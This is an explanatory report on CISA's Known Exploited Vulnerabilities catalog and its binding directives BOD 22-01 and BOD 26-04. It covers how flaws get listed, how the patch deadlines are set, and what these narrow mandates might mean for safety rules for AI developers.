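# CISA's binding operational directives and the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog as narrow mandates

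## Why CISA orders agencies to fix particular flaws

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), leads the defense of the federal government's civilian computer networks. It can give other federal agencies compulsory orders, called binding operational directives. The best known, BOD 22-01 of November 2021, was unusually specific. CISA published the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of software flaws that attackers had already used, and told civilian agencies to fix each one by a set date. In June 2026 CISA replaced that order with BOD 26-04, which keeps the list and sets new deadlines that bind agencies from 7 December 2026.

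Much security regulation tells an organization to study its own risks and manage them sensibly, and lets it decide how. CISA instead orders agencies to fix particular flaws, and it is rare for a government to have tried this at scale over several years. That makes its orders a useful test case for anyone who writes safety rules, including rules for companies that build advanced AI.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

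A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do something the program should not allow, such as reading another person's mail or running their own code on the machine. An exploit is a working method for taking advantage of the mistake, often a short program. A patch is the vendor's update that corrects it. A flaw is called a zero-day when attackers have an exploit before a patch exists. When the patch comes first, attackers can learn about the flaw from it and race to exploit machines that have not been updated. Installing a patch can take a large organization a while because it has to find every affected machine, test the update and schedule the interruption.

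Attackers often need to combine more than one flaw, which is called "chaining." The first flaw lets them in, and the next ones extend their control. In 2021, attackers chained four flaws to break into Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server.

A flaw gets two labels once it becomes public. The first is a CVE ID (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a serial number such as CVE-2021-26855 for one of the Exchange flaws. It lets a vendor, a scanning tool and a government order refer to the same flaw, but doesn't indicate how dangerous the flaw is. The second is a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which reflects factors such as how much damage a successful attack would do and how easy the attack is. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, assign scores in a public database that holds more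 than 160,000 flaws, according to CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 22-01* (2022), a set of briefing slides. In the slides, "critical" means a score above 9 and "high" means one between 7 and 9. The base score doesn't account for whether anyone is using the flaw.

### Too many serious flaws

CISA's early orders relied on that score. In 2015 the DHS unit that later became CISA saw that agencies sometimes took 200 to 300 days to fix flaws, and it ordered them to fix critical ones within a month. A 2019 directive, BOD 19-02, shortened the deadline and added high-rated flaws. Both orders covered systems that CISA could scan from the internet.

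The number of new vulnerabilities had grown, and so many were rated critical or high that the ratings did little to help agencies decide which to fix first. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021), the fact sheet that accompanied BOD 22-01, lists 6,487 new vulnerabilities for 2015, 17,305 for 2018 and 18,358 for 2020. Of the 2020 total, 10,342 (56%) were critical or high. That is about 28 a day, though no agency faced all of them because none runs every affected product.

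CISA contrasted this with the share of all known vulnerabilities that attackers had publicly exploited, which was less than 4%. The agency attributes the figure to an unnamed study of historical data going back to 2019, and writes "only 4%" in one place and "less than 4%" in another. The figure can include only attacks that somebody noticed, so the true share is presumably higher. But it would have to be many times higher for the score to look like a good guide to what attackers do.

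The speed of attackers made the mismatch worse. Of the flaws they exploited, they were using 42% on the day of disclosure, 50% within two days and 75% within 28 days. A rule that gives agencies a month to fix every serious flaw therefore puts most of the work into flaws that nobody is attacking, and its deadline falls after attacks have begun on three quarters of the exploited ones.

The score can also understate the danger of a flaw. CISA points out that attackers have done great damage with flaws rated medium or even low, while many critical flaws are so complex that nobody has ever seen an attack that uses them. The four Exchange flaws all ended up rated "high", the less urgent of the two classes in the 2019 directive. CISA issued a separate emergency order for them, as it did for the compromise of SolarWinds' Orion software and the flaws in Pulse Connect Secure, a remote-access product.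 CISA created the catalog partly so that it could stop writing a new order for every such flaw.

The catalog opened with 290 entries. By mid-July 2022 it had 787, compared with 56,342 critical and high vulnerabilities on record, or about one entry for every 72. The list is much shorter than the 4% figure would suggest, since 4% of 160,000 is 6,400. Some of the gap must come from the conditions for listing, because CISA also requires a CVE ID, a clear remedy and evidence it considers reliable. A flaw can therefore be known to be exploited, in the everyday sense, without being listed in the catalog.

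According to CISA, BOD 22-01 was the first government-wide requirement to fix flaws on internal systems as well as internet-facing ones. The older requirements stayed in force, so until 2026 agencies had to fix flaws on internet-facing systems based on severity score and flaws on any system if they were in the catalog. BOD 26-04 revoked BOD 22-01 and the severity-based directive and merged them into one scheme, in which a catalog listing is one of four factors that decide how urgent a fix is. CISA (2026) described the aim as acting fast on high-risk flaws and deferring the rest.

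CISA made the change partly because of AI. In *BOD 26-04* (2026), it warned that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attack on those who have not installed it. CISA also expects AI to find more flaws, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. If that is right, the sorting problem of 2021 will get harder, because agencies will have more flaws to sort and less time to patch them.

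### The legal power

CISA's authority to issue binding operational directives comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). Section 3552(b)(1) of Title 44 of the U.S. Code defines a directive as "a compulsory direction to an agency" to protect federal information and systems from a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or risk. Under the same definition, a directive must follow the policies of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' security policy. OMB's Director may revise or repeal a directive that does not.

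Section 3553(b)(2) gives the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to develop directives and oversee how agencies carry them out, in consultation with OMB. In practice, CISA does this for the Secretary. Directives may include "requirements for the mitigation of exigent risks", the category that best fits patching orders, and other operational requirements. The Secretary must also make sure that directives do not conflict with NIST's security standards. *Information Technology* (2020), by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, reports that NIST officials said DHS often contacted them only a week or two before issuing a directive. DHS changed its procedure the following month.

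Section 3554 of the U.S. Code (2024) makes the head of each agency responsible for complying with these directives. The directives cannot cover national security systems, which are those used for intelligence, codes, military command or weapons, and those that hold classified information. They also cannot cover other Defense Department and intelligence agency systems if a breach would have a "debilitating impact" on their mission. The exemption applies to individual systems rather than to the whole department.

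The power is also limited to government systems. It covers a system that a contractor runs on an agency's behalf, but not the contractor's own office network. CISA urges private companies to fix the flaws in the catalog too, but it cannot make them. In a binding operational directive, one part of the executive branch instructs another, which is much simpler legally than regulating private companies, since they can sue.

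In 2015, Congress added a second instrument, the emergency directive, in section 3553(h). The Secretary may issue one when a threat, vulnerability or incident poses a "substantial threat" to an agency's information security, and may order any lawful action on the affected systems. Because the power is so wide, it has tighter limits. The Secretary must give reasons, choose the least intrusive means, state how long the directive will last and keep that period as short as practicable.

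CISA's emergency directives can require agencies to act within days. On 25 February 2026, CISA issued Emergency Directive 26-03 about Cisco equipment that manages wide-area networks. Agencies had until the end of 26 February to report which affected systems they had and until 5 p.m. on 27 February to install the updates, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Calls on Agencies to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* (2026). Two weeks later, CISA (2026) added further actions. By contrast, BOD 26-02, an ordinary binding directive from the same month, gave agencies 12 to 18 months to replace network-edge devices that their makers no longer support, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* (2026).

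Emergency directives are also temporary. HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives* (2026) describes how CISA closed ten of them at once. They can come earlier than a catalog entry, which requires evidence of exploitation. When CISA issued Emergency Directive 25-02, about another Exchange flaw, it knew of no attacks that used the flaw. BOD 22-01 was legally a standing order, but each new catalog entry worked like a small emergency directive that CISA did not have to draft.

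### Narrow mandates and process frameworks

A duty of this kind is a narrow mandate, meaning one that specifies the trigger, the required act, the deadline, the evidence of completion, and who checks it. A process framework requires an organization to assess and manage its own risks but doesn't specify the particular acts. Federal agencies are subject to both under FISMA. Section 3554(b) requires every agency to run an information security program, with periodic risk assessments and policies that "cost-effectively reduce information security risks to an acceptable level". That duty appears below beside the central duty of BOD 22-01.

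| | Fix each listed flaw (BOD 22-01) | Run a security program (FISMA) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | CISA adds a flaw to the catalog | None; the duty is continuous |
| Required act | Apply the listed fix, or take the product off the network | Whatever the agency's own risk assessment supports |
| Deadline | The date in the catalog, by default two weeks for recent flaws | "Periodic" assessments; tests at least once a year |
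| Evidence | The status of each flaw, on a federal dashboard | A documented program and an annual report on how well it works |
| Checker | CISA | The agency's inspector general or an outside auditor, once a year |

The two duties differ mainly in who judges the risk. Under the program duty, the agency decides what an "acceptable level" of risk is, and an auditor later assesses that decision. Two competent auditors could disagree. Under the catalog duty, CISA has already made the judgment for everyone by listing the flaw, which leaves only the factual question of whether the vulnerable version is still on the network.

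Most real orders mix process duties with specific requirements. The first action in BOD 22-01 was a process duty, which gave agencies 60 days to update their procedures, assign roles and set up internal tracking. The FISMA program also includes some specific requirements, such as yearly tests. But the two duties in the table differ about as much as any two in federal security law.

An agency's duty to run a security program is much broader than the catalog. It includes staff training, incident response and continuity of operations, and in principle it extends to risks that nobody has listed yet. The catalog covers only flaws that have a CVE identifier, a record of attacks and a remedy. CISA advises against using it as the only basis for deciding what to fix.

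The narrow form very likely makes compliance clearer, because anyone can see whether an agency has done what a directive requires, but that doesn't establish that it improves security. An agency could clear every entry on time and still suffer a break-in through an unlisted flaw or a stolen password. Time its staff spent on the catalog was also time taken from other work, which may have mattered more. The case that the narrow form improves security rests mostly on the 4% figure. If attackers keep to a small set of flaws, an hour spent on that set should remove more danger than an hour spent on anything else. This prediction is plausible, but testing it means finding out whether agencies fix listed flaws sooner than they otherwise would, whether they suffer fewer intrusions as a result, and how they have fared under the broader duties. The answer bears on whether anyone could write safety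 duties for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, with the same five parts filled in.

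## How a flaw gets into the KEV catalog

An agency's duty to fix a flaw begins when CISA adds it to the catalog, so the rules for adding flaws determine what the mandate covers. CISA set three criteria under BOD 22-01: a CVE ID, reliable evidence that someone has exploited the flaw, and a clear action agencies can take against it.

Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, describe the work CISA's staff may have to do before a flaw meets the criteria. A zero-day may not have a CVE ID when attacks begin, so CISA works with the vendor and the CVE Program, which oversees the IDs, to get one. Staff also search vendors' websites, mailing lists and security forums for a remedy. If they find none, they urge the vendor to speed up its patch or clarify its advice, which can take days. If there is no official patch, CISA looks for other ways to tell the public how to protect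 itself, and it leaves the flaw off the catalog unless it finds a suitable mitigation.

A remedy can be a patch or a workaround, such as a manual change to the product that blocks the attack. If the vendor no longer supports the product, the remedy is to take it off the network. This criterion keeps CISA from ordering agencies to fix a flaw that nobody knows how to fix.

### What counts as evidence

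CISA treats a flaw as exploited if someone has run malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. A failed attempt also counts, even if the target wasn't vulnerable or was a honeypot (a decoy machine that defenders put online to attract attackers). Security research, proofs of concept (code that demonstrates an exploit) and scanning the internet for vulnerable machines don't count. CISA also doesn't consider how easy the flaw would be to exploit.

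A severe flaw with a public exploit stays off the catalog until someone uses it in an attack. A minor flaw can be added after even a failed attack on a decoy. At the end of November 2026, 224 entries, about 12% of the catalog, had severity scores below 7, according to *KEV catalog comparison*, a page on the security news site 0dayNews. The 2019 directive covered only critical and high-rated flaws, so it would not have applied to any of them.

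CISA checks some reports of exploitation more closely than others, depending on their source. It accepts a vendor's security advisory as accurate. When a security company, a researcher or a partner government reports an attack directly, CISA meets them to discuss the evidence. It also adds exploited flaws that it uncovers while responding to incidents. Its analysts search public sources every day. They check the wording of news stories, academic papers and press releases from companies other than the vendor, and go back to the original source. They review material from paid threat-intelligence services in a similar way, including honeypot detections and malware found in real attacks.

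Trusting vendors' advisories makes sense because few companies would invent attacks on their own products. The bigger problem is that vendors may not report real attacks, either because they prefer not to publicize them or because, as Goldstein and colleagues point out, they may not be tracking early exploitation. Skilled attackers also leave few traces, so even CISA's best sources may have incomplete evidence.

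If CISA doesn't consider information from press reports and similar sources "100% accurate", it makes an internal note and waits for more. That sounds stricter than the published criterion of "reliable evidence". CISA has good reason to be strict, because a mistaken entry makes every civilian agency that runs the product do urgent work for nothing. But being strict also means CISA will sometimes wait while real attacks continue.

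Staff apply another test beyond the three criteria. Tod Beardsley, a former head of CISA's KEV section, describes it in *From two weeks to three days*, an interview published by runZero, the security company where he now works. Before listing a flaw, staff confirmed that the incident mattered to federal interests, which included state and local governments, critical infrastructure and allied nations. Most serious attacks would meet this test, but it leaves CISA some discretion, so someone outside the agency who knows of an attack can't be certain that CISA will list the flaw.

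### From first report to due date

CISA says it updates the catalog within 24 hours of "known exploitation evidence". The 24 hours start when CISA has the evidence, which may be long after the first attack. The other two criteria can also delay a listing, since CISA will not add a flaw that lacks an ID or a remedy.

A flaw in FortiMail, Fortinet's email security product, shows how fast the process can move. The Japanese news site Security NEXT reported attacks on it while Fortinet was still preparing a fixed version. CISA added the flaw on Thursday 1 October 2026 and gave agencies until Sunday. The entry's main fields are below, with details from Security NEXT's *米当局、脆弱性4件を「悪用脆弱性リスト」に追加* (2026).

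| Field | FortiMail entry |
|---|---|
| CVE ID | CVE-2026-104286 |
| Vendor and product | Fortinet, FortiMail |
| Type of flaw, part of the entry's name | Path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the folder that a program should stay in |
| Description | An attacker can write files to the machine with a specially crafted web request, without logging in |
| Date added | 1 October 2026 |
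| Required action | Fix the flaw and investigate whether attackers have already broken in |
| Due date | 4 October 2026 |

If Fortinet's update was not ready by 1 October, CISA must have listed the flaw based on a mitigation, which its criteria allow.

An entry also has a field for notes and one for whether ransomware gangs are known to use the flaw. CISA can change an entry after publishing it, so an agency that reads it only once may miss something it needs to know. On 18 November 2026, CISA listed a flaw in Synology's storage software with the ransomware field set to "Unknown", and five days later it changed the field to "Known". 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log*, which tracks such edits hourly, notes that due dates can change too.

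### Removal and growth

The only reason CISA gives for removing a flaw from the catalog is that the vendor's update causes an unforeseen problem worse than the flaw itself. CISA restores the entry once the vendor solves the problem. It doesn't remove flaws for being old or because attacks seem to have stopped, and its published rules have no procedure for an entry whose evidence turns out to be wrong. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, keeps its own list and seems more willing to reverse a decision. It added one flaw on 5 November 2026 and removed it the next day.

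CISA can also add old flaws at any time. It includes flaws in products that their makers have abandoned, because some agencies may still use them. An entry therefore means that someone has exploited the flaw, but not necessarily that attackers are using it now. In *KEVology*, Beardsley objects that people often treat the catalog as a simple compliance checklist, when its purpose is to help them decide what to fix first. For civilian agencies, though, it is also a compliance checklist, and CISA almost never removes an entry.

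The catalog had 1,814 entries by early December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*. The yearly figures below combine the monthly counts in 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Additions by Month* with a count for 2026 from KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026).

| Year | Total at end of period | Flaws added |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 (from 3 November) | 311 | 311 |
| 2022 | 866 | 555 |
| 2023 | 1,053 | 187 |
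| 2024 | 1,239 | 186 |
| 2025 | 1,484 | 245 |
| 2026 (to 27 November) | 1,808 | 324 |

The early numbers are large because CISA was adding a backlog of older flaws. Of the 290 flaws in the first list, 182 dated from 2017 to 2020. CISA added 226 more in March 2022, and by the end of June it had listed 785, more than it added in 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined.

Additions rose by about a third in 2025, and in 2026 they were running 45% ahead of the same part of 2025. Most of the 2026 increase came after July. CISA added 152 flaws between August and 27 November, compared with 72 in the same months a year earlier. KBY Technologies found that 71% of the 2026 additions had a CVE number from that year. The share with a number from 2023 or earlier was 13%, down from 22% in the same part of 2025, so the recent growth doesn't come from clearing another backlog. The number of vendors with at least one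 new entry also rose, from 92 to 123.

Attackers may be exploiting more flaws, or defenders may be catching more of them, and the counts don't show which. KBY Technologies counted 28 flaws that CISA marked as used in ransomware attacks in 2026, against 29 in the same part of 2025. CISA sometimes adds the mark long after it lists a flaw, so the 2026 figure will probably rise. An earlier count by SecurityWeek (2026) found only 24 marked flaws among the additions for all of 2025, fewer than KBY later found for just part of that year. The similar totals are therefore only weak evidence that the most damaging attacks haven't become more common.

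### Exploited flaws that are missing or late

Other organizations also keep lists of exploited flaws, which can reveal gaps in CISA's. *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs*, from Luxembourg's computer incident response center (CIRCL), compares five lists. On 18 September 2026 they together contained 2,976 flaws. CISA's catalog included 1,715 of them and lacked the other 1,261 (42%).

CISA probably overlooked at least some of the 1,261 missing flaws, but the five lists aren't enough to show that it overlooked all of them. The longest list, from a service called Previdian, had 2,893 entries, all based on public reports, and CISA is wary of many such reports. For 56% of the flaws on the five lists, exploitation had been reported but not directly observed. Some of the missing flaws also presumably have no remedy or don't matter to federal agencies. But another list comes from the Shadowserver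 Foundation, which records attacks on its own honeypots, and CISA's definition of exploitation includes such attacks.

ENISA's list is a stricter comparison because it is short and relies on reports from national response teams. It had 92 flaws at the end of November 2026, and 20 of them were not in CISA's catalog, according to 0dayNews. Of the 72 flaws on both lists, ENISA had the earlier date for 16 and the same date as CISA for the other 56. These figures somewhat overstate ENISA's lead, because its date for a flaw can be earlier than the day it marked the flaw as exploited.

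The delay in listing CVE-2026-1340 is harder to explain. ENISA's date for the flaw is 29 January 2026 and CIRCL's is 3 February, but CISA didn't list it until 8 April. CISA may still have kept its 24-hour promise if it had no evidence it accepted until April, but that wouldn't have helped an agency that ran the product and was waiting for a listing.

CIRCL also calculated that half of CISA's entries appeared more than 251 days after the flaw's CVE record was published. A quarter appeared within about eight days. The 251-day figure is a poor measure of lateness, because it includes the backlog and because attackers sometimes start exploiting a flaw years after its disclosure.

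The catalog also has few entries for the open-source libraries that programmers build into other software. *KEVGraph* (Omondi, 2026) examined 924 JavaScript projects and found 1,046 known vulnerabilities in the libraries they used, only five of which were in the catalog. Attackers may rarely use such flaws, or investigators may not trace an attack on an application to a library inside it. When a library is listed, CISA names the original vendor and its patch, but an agency that has the same code inside another company's product must ask that company for a fix.

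The third criterion keeps a flaw out of the catalog if it has no patch or workaround, even if attackers are already using it. The mandate therefore doesn't cover the flaw when agencies are most exposed. CISA can still issue an emergency directive, but it has to write one for that flaw.

The catalog also excludes stolen passwords and misconfigurations, such as a storage folder that an agency has left open to the public, because CVE IDs identify flaws in products. The distinction can seem arbitrary. In November 2026 CISA listed a flaw in Cisco's Expressway software because the product contained a built-in password. If an attacker tricks an employee into revealing a password, the result may be just as bad, but CISA has no product flaw to list and sets no deadline. Even a perfect catalog could prevent only some breaches, because others don't begin with an exploited flaw.

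### Unreliable exploitation dates

For most flaws in the catalog, nobody outside the investigation can tell when the attacks began. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) of CIRCL ran into this problem in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* when they tried to measure how long attackers exploit flaws before a fix is available. They collected open records on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. For each one, they looked for the earliest dated evidence of an attack and of a patch.

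For 2,401 of the flaws (64%), the earliest attack date was the day a catalog listed the flaw. Only 875 had a date from a direct observation, such as an attack on a honeypot. In 1,041 cases, the date was a day when somebody added or imported a large batch of entries, such as the day CISA launched its catalog, and the attacks had started earlier, often by years.

Dated evidence of patches was even scarcer, and little remained once the researchers had removed the comparisons that they couldn't trust.

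| Vulnerabilities | Number |
|---|---|
| With evidence of exploitation | 3,758 |
| With dated evidence of both exploitation and a patch | 590 |
| Remaining without dates from batch days | 455 |
| Remaining without same-day pairs whose order is unknown | 366 |
| Of these, patch evidence came first | 307 |
| Of these, exploitation evidence came first | 59 |

For the last 59, the median gap was 7.6 days. The time during which attackers had an exploit and defenders had no patch could be longer or shorter than that. For 50 of the 59, the gap was measured from a catalog listing, and most of the patch dates came from Red Hat, a distributor that packages other people's software and may release a fix after the original developers do. The other 307 cases don't show that patches usually come before attacks, because most of them are old flaws that vendors had patched long before a catalog listed them.

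In a first run, 40% of the exploitation dates in the records were actually the dates when someone published exploit code. When Bonhomme and Dulaunoy corrected this, the number of flaws that seemed to have been exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

All this is a reason to be careful with precise claims about how fast attackers move, including CISA's 2021 statement that they use 42% of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure, because such figures depend on the accuracy of the dates behind them. An agency's deadline runs from the date of listing, which is public and exact, so the mandate can be applied without knowing when attacks began. But the uncertainty makes the results harder to judge, since an agency can meet every deadline without knowing how long it was exposed beforehand. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy suggest that catalogs publish the date of the first observed attack separately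 from the date of listing.

### Dependence on the CVE Program

CISA controls the catalog, but it relies on others to assign each flaw's CVE ID. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, runs the CVE Program with CISA's sponsorship. The IDs come from CVE Numbering Authorities, volunteers that include software vendors, open-source projects and research groups. A vendor can be the authority for its own products, so CISA may need an ID from the company whose product is under attack. But an authority can reserve an ID before it publishes any details, so CISA can list a flaw before its CVE record is public. CIRCL counted 61 such cases.

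BOD 26-04 made the IDs more important. CISA now publishes, for every CVE ID, whether the flaw is in the catalog, whether an attacker could automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack would give. Agencies combine this information with which of their machines the public can reach to determine how quickly they must act. The scheme doesn't cover flaws without an ID, even dangerous ones.

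In April 2025, MITRE warned that its federal contract to run the CVE program was about to expire, and CISA extended the funding at the last moment. A lapse would not have affected flaws already in the catalog. But if new CVE IDs had stopped being issued, CISA could not have listed newly discovered flaws without changing its criteria.

Agencies and their suppliers also rely on NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores, product names and other details to each CVE record. NIST calls this work enrichment and has struggled to keep up with it as the number of new flaws has grown. In 2026 it decided to prioritize flaws in the KEV catalog. *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management* (todb, 2026) reports that NIST also invited experts to advise it by 13 October on using AI to fix the database.

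Giving listed flaws priority is sensible if NIST can't process everything. But it also makes a late listing more harmful, because a flaw that attackers are already using, but that CISA hasn't yet listed, may now wait longer for the product details that help agencies find it on their networks.

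## How the deadlines are set

Under BOD 22-01, each listed flaw had the same due date for every agency and machine. BOD 26-04, the fourth deadline rule since 2015, makes the deadline depend on the machine as well as the flaw, so an agency may have three days to fix a flaw on one server and two weeks to fix the same flaw on another.

| Order | Flaws covered | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 directive | Critical flaws on internet-facing systems | 30 days |
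| BOD 19-02 (2019) | Critical flaws on internet-facing systems | 15 days |
| BOD 19-02 (2019) | High-rated flaws on internet-facing systems | 30 days |
| BOD 22-01 (2021) | Listed flaws with a CVE ID from 2021 or later | Two weeks |
| BOD 22-01 (2021) | Listed flaws with an older CVE ID | Six months |
| BOD 26-04 (2026) | All flaws with a CVE ID | 3, 14 or 60 days, or until the next major upgrade |

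The two oldest directives set deadlines by CVSS score. Under BOD 19-02, an agency had 15 days to fix a flaw scored 9.1 and 30 days to fix one scored 8.9, even if attackers were exploiting only the second.

BOD 22-01 replaced the score with the catalog. By default, the deadline then depended only on the year in the CVE ID, and agencies had six months to fix older flaws and two weeks to fix recent ones. Six months is a long time to leave a flaw that attackers have used, but most of the first list was a backlog of older flaws, which agencies could hardly have cleared in two weeks. CISA could shorten either period if it saw a grave risk to the government. From spring 2022, it usually gave agencies three weeks, a week more than the default for recent flaws.

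In May 2026, Trump administration officials were discussing a three-day limit for listed flaws because of AI-driven attacks, according to ExecutiveGov's *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Push Federal Agencies Toward Faster Vulnerability Patching*. BOD 26-04, which followed in June, reserves that limit for the most dangerous combinations of flaw and machine. The three days are calendar days, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026), so the fix for a flaw that CISA lists on a Friday can be due on Monday. IANS Research considers the deadlines unusually aggressive and shorter than those of most large companies with well-run security programs.

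### Four questions

An agency finds its deadline by answering four yes-or-no questions. CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University center that studies software vulnerabilities, defines them in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Is the machine publicly exposed? It is if outsiders can reach it over a public network, such as the internet, without logging in. Its physical location makes no difference.
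- Is the attack automatable? It is if attackers can reliably automate finding targets, preparing the exploit, delivering it and running it.
- Does the attacker gain total control? The answer is yes if the exploit gives full control of the vulnerable software or reveals all the information on the system. Anything less counts as partial control, including an exploit with only a small chance of giving full control.

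The questions come from a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). SSVC uses a decision tree in which each set of answers leads directly to an action, whereas a CVSS score rates a flaw with a number and each organization has to decide how to respond. The usual version of SSVC covers exploitation, automation, technical impact and the effect on the organization's mission, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki, and assigns one of four levels of urgency, called Track, Track*, Attend and Act.

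CISA kept the questions about automation and control. It used the catalog to determine whether a flaw counts as exploited, added the question about exposure, and replaced the levels of urgency with deadlines. It left out the question about the mission, so a server that pays out benefits has the same deadline as one that shows the cafeteria menu if they have the same flaw and are equally exposed.

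This makes the rule less sensitive to what an agency stands to lose, but much easier to apply and check. CISA answers the other three questions itself, so an agency only has to work out which of its machines are exposed. CISA's version of SSVC leaves agencies little room to weigh their own circumstances, which SSVC was meant to let each organization do.

These answers still require judgment, since two experts could disagree about whether attackers can "reliably" automate an exploit, and CISA decides for everyone. It may also have to change its answer. When Citrix patched a flaw in its NetScaler network devices on 30 June 2026, it described the flaw as a memory error that could make them unstable. On 14 August, the security company watchTowr Labs showed that attackers could use the flaw to run their own code without logging in. Until then, anyone relying on Citrix's description would probably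 have answered "partial" to the question about control.

### The sixteen combinations

The four questions have 16 possible sets of answers. The table below uses CERT/CC's values, and each row shows the deadlines for the same kind of flaw on the same machine with and without a catalog listing.

| Publicly exposed? | Automatable? | Control gained | Deadline if unlisted | Deadline if listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
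| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, with forensic triage |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, with forensic triage |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, with forensic triage |

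A listing shortens the deadline in seven of the eight rows. In the last row the deadline is already three days, and the listing adds forensic triage, a quick check for signs that someone broke into the machine before the fix. Changing the answer on exposure or automation alters the deadline less often, in six of eight cases, and changing the answer on control alters it in four.

A flaw that is not in the catalog can have a three-day deadline if attackers can automate its exploitation, it gives them total control, and it is on an exposed machine. CISA no longer waits for evidence of an attack before setting that deadline. BOD 19-02 would have allowed at least 15 days.

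AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* quotes a short version of the rule that Chris Butera, CISA's acting executive assistant director for cybersecurity, gave reporters. Under this version, an agency has three days to fix a flaw with at least three of four attributes: a catalog listing, exposure, automation and total control. That matches the table exactly, but the number of attributes doesn't determine the longer deadlines. A flaw with only one attribute may be due in 14 days if the attribute is a listing, in 60 days if it is exposure or automation, or at the next upgrade if it is total control.

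Several published summaries get these details wrong. Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, gives a three-day deadline for every listed flaw that allows total control, but the deadline is 14 days if the flaw isn't automatable and the machine isn't exposed. ComplianceHub.Wiki writes that a flaw can wait for the next upgrade if it meets none of the four criteria, but an unlisted flaw that allows total control can also wait if it is neither automatable nor on an exposed machine.

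BOD 26-04 is looser than the two directives it replaced in some cases and stricter in others. BOD 19-02 gave agencies 30 days to fix a high-rated flaw on an internet-facing system. They now have 60 days if the flaw isn't in the KEV catalog, isn't automatable and gives only partial control. Unlisted flaws on internal machines had no deadline under the old directives. They all have one now, though it is sometimes only the next upgrade.

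### Taking a machine off the internet

Suppose an agency runs a document server that anyone on the internet can reach. CISA lists a flaw in it that gives an attacker total control, but only after an employee opens a malicious file, so the attack can't be automated. The agency must fix the server within three days and carry out forensic triage. If it moves the server to an internal network that outsiders can't reach, the deadline becomes 14 days. CISA intends deadlines to change with the facts like this, according to Inside Privacy.

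Now suppose the flaw is in the server's login page, and a script can exploit it without an employee's help. All four answers are yes, and the agency again has three days. This time, moving the server to the internal network would not extend the deadline, because a listed flaw that is automatable and gives total control has a three-day deadline on any machine. CISA presumably has in mind an attacker already inside the network who can run the script against every machine there.

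Taking a machine off the internet extends the deadline in six of the eight cases. The exceptions are the login-page flaw and a listed flaw that isn't automatable and gives only partial control, which is due in 14 days either way. This incentive is sensible because an agency that can't patch quickly can still reduce the danger quickly.

The rule has a gap, though, because the table, read literally, no longer requires forensic triage of the document server once it is on the internal network. An attacker may have broken in while outsiders could still reach the server, and moving it doesn't remove anything the attacker left behind, so a careful agency would still examine it.

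Catalog entries also don't fit this rule neatly, because each has a single due date, while exposure varies from machine to machine. For some listed flaws exposure makes no difference, so CISA can work out the date from its own answers, but for the rest it has to make an assumption about exposure. On 26 August 2026 it added six flaws and gave agencies three days for two of them and 14 days for the other four, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. The NetScaler flaw was due in three days, and a 2015 flaw in a Red Hat component was due in 14. The Red Hat flaw can give full control of a machine only to an attacker who already has access to it, so CISA may have assumed that outsiders couldn't use it directly.

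### How many flaws have a three-day deadline

CISA expects few flaws to need such speed. In an initial analysis at one large civilian agency, only 1% of "vulnerability instances" fell into the three-day category, and more than 60% could wait until the next system upgrade. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026) quotes these figures from a blog post by Butera and Jonathan Spring, a senior technical adviser at CISA. AFCEA's article presents the figures as true of federal agencies in general, which one agency's results can't establish.

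An "instance" presumably means one flaw on one machine. If so, 1% can still be a lot of work. An agency with 500,000 instances would have to fix 5,000 in three days. The figure also doesn't show how often new three-day deadlines will be set. Tod Beardsley, the former head of CISA's KEV section, expects them to be frequent. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes him as "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can patch at that pace today.

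Beardsley and CISA could both be right, because a small share of an agency's flaws can still produce frequent emergencies. CISA added 152 flaws to the catalog between August and 27 November 2026, or about nine a week. Of the seven it added on 25 and 26 August, three had a three-day deadline. No agency runs every affected product, but each agency needs staff who can respond at any time, including weekends.

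When reporters asked whether the deadline was realistic, Butera said CISA had chosen three days over 24 hours because three days was fast and agencies could meet it. CISA had discussed the new deadlines with only a few agencies beforehand. It hopes agencies can find time for urgent fixes by deferring less important ones.

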